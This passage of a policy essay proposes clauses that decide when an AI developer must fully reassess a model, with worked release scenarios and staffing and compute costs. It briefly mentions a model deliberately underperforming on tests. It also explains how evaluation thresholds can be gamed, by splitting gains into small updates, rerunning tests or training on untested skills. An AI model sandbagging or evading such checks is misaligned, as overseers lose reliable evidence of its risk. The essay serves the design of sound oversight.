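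9. Backstop. We also complete a full assessment if we can reasonably foresee a way for the model to cause severe harm that its last assessment did not address. Any employee or outside reviewer can raise such a concern, and we answer in writing within ten business days. We never use this clause to cancel an assessment that another clause requires.

Most of the parts come from existing texts.

| Clause | Where its parts come from |
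|---|---|
| Covered models | Compute thresholds in Californian and European law; the Frontier Model Forum's exception for biological data |
| Derived models | OpenAI's clause on distilled and updated models; the reference model in the European Commission's Code |
| Tested version | OpenAI's tests of the version it expects to release; hashes from ordinary software practice |
| Stages | OpenAI's division between internal and external deployment; SB 53's exception for evaluation |
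| Screening | The Code's light evaluations; the trigger points in METR's example |
| Full assessment | Google DeepMind's comparison with the last assessed checkpoint; OpenAI's clause on changed conditions of use |
| Interval | The six months in Anthropic's 2024 policy and in the Code; the Code's 15 business days |
| Record | The American nuclear rule on written evaluations; the Code's ten years |
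| Backstop | The Code's rule of interpretation; the former power of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer to order an assessment |

The figures of 10^24 FLOP, 2,000 tasks and ten points are invented. The Code lets a developer disregard "minor increases" in capability that cause no material increase in risk, and calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error, but it has no equivalent of the ten points. Clause 6 turns both phrases into numbers that a reviewer can apply without knowing what the developer considers minor.

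The sentence about the first complete run is meant to stop staff from repeating a test until they like the result. It resembles preregistration, in which a developer writes down its methods and scoring rules before testing starts. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers may do this to prevent "fishing" for specific results. The Forum also says an unexpectedly low score needs attention because it can mean that the test is faulty or that the model is deliberately underperforming.

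The duty to record every determination goes further than most of the sources do. In METR's example, the developer documents each decision that a model is similarly safe or safer, along with the rationale and evidence. The European Commission's Code calls for developers to keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessments, but a developer might not consider a decision to skip an assessment key.

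These clauses may be too strict in two places. METR's example would require only a light evaluation before a model runs significant internal operations, whereas clause 6 requires a full assessment of any model without a reference model. Clause 6 also applies to a weak model that the developer trains from scratch. According to the Forum, companies usually skip deeper assessment of models they expect to stay well below the frontier, because the early screening is enough evidence of lower risk.

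In another place, the definitions are too lenient. They leave out METR's evaluations at each doubling of effective compute because half-trained checkpoints are hard to test. A model could therefore become dangerous during training without setting off any trigger until it reached an outside system or somebody used the backstop.

### Six releases

Suppose a developer fully assesses a model called R on January 12, 2027, and R succeeds at half of the screening tasks in each area of risk. With 2,000 tasks per model, a measured gain below about 7.4 points passes the screening. The table applies the clauses to R, four models derived from R or versions of it, and one unrelated research model.

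| Release | What the clauses require | Evidence that settles it | Would two auditors agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day of fine-tuning makes R refuse more questions about chemical weapons | Screening only, but the chemistry score falls by 19 points, so staff must find the cause and repeat the test | The hashes, the training record and a second test on a variant that hardly ever refuses, which scores 51 percent | Yes |
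| A small model, trained with 4 × 10^23 FLOP on R's outputs, runs behind R's filters | Screening only, because it scores below R in every area | The source of the training data and both sets of scores | Yes |
| R, with unchanged weights, gets a tool for ordering laboratory supplies | Screening, which shows no gain, and a full assessment only if the backstop applies | The hash, tool list and scores settle the screening; nothing settles the backstop | Not about the backstop |
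| A new model, trained from scratch with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, writes training code for staff only | A full assessment before staff use the code | The access log, the code history and the date of the assessment | Yes, if the records are complete |
| R receives its fifth small update in a row, each 1.6 points better at hacking than the last | A full assessment, because the total gain is 8 points | R's score and the fifth update's score | Yes |
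| R itself is still on sale on August 9, 2027 | A full assessment, which is already overdue | The date on R's last assessment | Yes |

The small model falls below the compute threshold, but the clauses cover it because it learned from R. Putting it on customers' phones without the filters that run on the developer's own servers would remove safeguards and so trigger a full assessment, even though the model is weaker than R.

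The research model's date of first use may be harder to establish than the duty itself. If an engineer copied its code out of a sandbox by hand, an auditor would have to find that code in the company's files and trace it back to the model.

The fifth update shows why the first complete run has to count. If the update's true gain is exactly 8 points, an auditor who repeated the screening would have about a 36 percent chance of measuring less than 7.4 points and concluding that no assessment was due. Two auditors who check the recorded run instead will reach the same conclusion.

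Auditors might not agree if each designed a separate screening. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) warns that without technical standards, outside assessors can structure their work inconsistently. The clauses avoid this by having auditors check the developer's own recorded tests. Auditors could still agree that an assessment was due but disagree about how dangerous the model is.

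R's six months end on July 12, and the 15 extra business days end on August 2. Unlike the European Commission's Code, these clauses make no exception when a more capable model is about to launch.

The case of the tool for ordering laboratory supplies remains undecided, because two auditors with the same records could reasonably disagree. One could argue that R's assessment assumed a novice would have to choose and buy equipment without help, and that the tool removes this obstacle. The other could reply that suppliers check their customers, that the tool places orders only in the user's name, and that anyone can buy the same items from a website.

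The Code leaves a similar question open. It lists access to additional tools as a possible reason to update a model's report, but only if the change is "material". A developer could settle this case by requiring a full assessment for every tool that can spend money. But auditors might still disagree about a tool that reads private email, and any list of tools would soon be incomplete.

### What screening saves

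How much work these clauses create depends mainly on how many updates need a full assessment. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that a developer can compare a model's benchmark results with those of an earlier model within days. It estimates that testing whether a model removes a particular obstacle to serious harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill, can take from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the findings need more investigation.

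The Forum also describes simulations of much larger parts of an attack, in which novices might attempt a safe version of the work with and without a model's help. It calls these studies extremely resource intensive and suggests running them periodically instead of for every release, so the figures below exclude them.

Under the European Commission's Code, evaluators should have at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Suppose each full assessment takes ten people 20 days (200 person-days) and each screening takes two people three days (six person-days). For a developer that ships 30 updates a year, the totals are as follows.

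| Policy | Screenings | Full assessments | Person-days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully assess every update | 0 | 30 | 6,000 |
| Screen every update and fully assess two | 30 | 2 | 580 |
| Screen every update and fully assess five | 30 | 5 | 1,180 |
| Screen every update and fully assess ten | 30 | 10 | 2,180 |

Two full assessments a year is about the fewest that the six-month limit allows. The 30 screenings take 180 person-days in total, less than one full assessment, so they save effort if they avoid even one. With five full assessments, the developer does about a fifth of the work of fully assessing everything.

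The result doesn't depend on a full assessment taking 20 days. If it took ten business days, the developer would need 3,000 person-days to assess every update, compared with 680 to screen them all and fully assess five.

Screening also reduces delays. A developer with 30 updates a year ships one about every eight business days. If each had to wait 20 days for a full assessment, two or three assessments would usually be in progress at once, and customers would always be using a model several updates old. If screening left only five updates needing full assessments, the other 25 would wait three days each.

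These figures leave out the work of writing good tasks. If the developer spent 200 person-days a year on new tasks in each of three risk areas, the total with five full assessments would rise from 1,180 to 1,780 person-days, still less than a third of 6,000. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models, and they can probably afford a team of this size.

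Computing costs could be more of a problem. Each screening involves 12,000 attempts, with two models each attempting 2,000 tasks in each of three areas. At 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the UK AI Security Institute's limit for its narrower cyber tasks, 30 screenings could use 900 billion tokens a year. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, they would use 36 billion, so the developer has a strong reason to keep the tasks short.

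Screening will also miss some dangers. By design, it misses a true gain of exactly ten points about 5 percent of the time, and it can't detect a new ability that none of its tasks requires. Suppose three of the 30 updates introduce a danger that a full assessment would reveal, and screening flags only two of them. The third could reach customers and stay in use for up to six months before the next full assessment. A developer whose model is already close to a dangerous level might therefore choose a limit of five points and accept more full assessments.

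### Gaming the numbers

People who know exactly where a limit lies can stay just below it. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that measures should resist circumvention, partly by avoiding unnecessary "proxy terms or metrics". This objection applies to clause 6, because a ten-point gain on short automated tasks is only a proxy for danger.

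The clauses block the simplest tricks, such as dividing a large gain into small updates or repeating a test until the score drops. A developer could still train a model in hacking skills that the tasks don't cover. An outside evaluator could make this harder by choosing some of the tasks and keeping them secret from the people who train the model.

Vague wording is easier to exploit than a number, since a developer only has to conclude that a gain isn't "significant". To get around a number, staff have to change the training, the test or the records, which an auditor may be able to detect. The same passage of the Third Draft also says that measures should be specific and that developers should clearly understand how to meet them. But according to the changelog of METR's example, the final Code was less specific about trigger points than the draft.

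### Keeping the rules up to date

Saturated tests and old compute thresholds would make these clauses less useful over time. The European Commission's Third Draft says the Code needs to balance specific commitments with the flexibility to update quickly. It suggests doing this partly by referring to sources that change over time, such as incident databases and consensus standards.

In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed updating the Code every quarter and letting developers comply with a version up to one quarter old, so they had time to plan. He also wanted those updating it to consider the trigger that determines which models the Code covers, because the trigger and the duties "cannot be cleanly separated".

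A developer could similarly put the numbers and the list of tests in a schedule that it reviews every quarter, while leaving the definitions unchanged. Old numbers would stay in force until new ones replaced them.

Brundage was writing about rules that outsiders draft, but a company that writes its own rules could use a quarterly review to relax any limit it was about to exceed. A stricter limit could take effect after one quarter, as in his proposal, but a looser one should not apply to any model already in training when the company announced the change. The company should also publish its reason for each change.

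### Time for better testing

Anthropic's experience with its old three-month rule makes it reasonable to worry that precise triggers will take time away from developing better tests. This objection is strongest against a rule that requires a full assessment after every small change.

A team of ten people has about 2,200 person-days a year. If it had to assess 30 updates fully, it could spend only 73 person-days on each, a little over a third of the 200 it needs. If it screened every update, spent 600 person-days writing new tasks and fully assessed five updates, it would have 284 person-days for each of the five. Under the European Commission's Code, developers also need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. After an update that improved only a model's hacking ability, for instance, they might be able to reuse much of the work on biology.

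Staff may also start to treat a passed screening as proof that a model is safe. The Frontier Model Forum says no one can yet reliably predict how improvements on particular benchmarks will translate into real-world capabilities. A passed screening is evidence only that the model has not improved much on the tasks tested.

### A backstop for what the rules miss

No set of triggers will catch every dangerous change. Under the European Commission's Code, developers should therefore interpret all measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If a developer used a gap in the wording to avoid assessing a plainly dangerous change, the AI Office could object that this reading defeats the Code's purpose.

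A company's own framework may have no regulator to make that objection, so clause 9 gives the job to employees and outside reviewers. The clause would work poorly as the main rule because people can disagree about what a developer could reasonably foresee. It does less harm as a backstop because it can only add assessments, not cancel them.

An employee could raise the first auditor's argument about the laboratory tool before it came into use. The developer would have to reply within ten business days, and its record would show whether it had considered the point about suppliers. An auditor might still be unable to tell whether the developer reached the right answer.

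If staff raised 20 such concerns a year and two people spent two days answering each, the clause would take 80 person-days a year, less than half the time needed for one full assessment. If the developer rejected all 20, a reviewer could compare its reasons with how the models later behaved.
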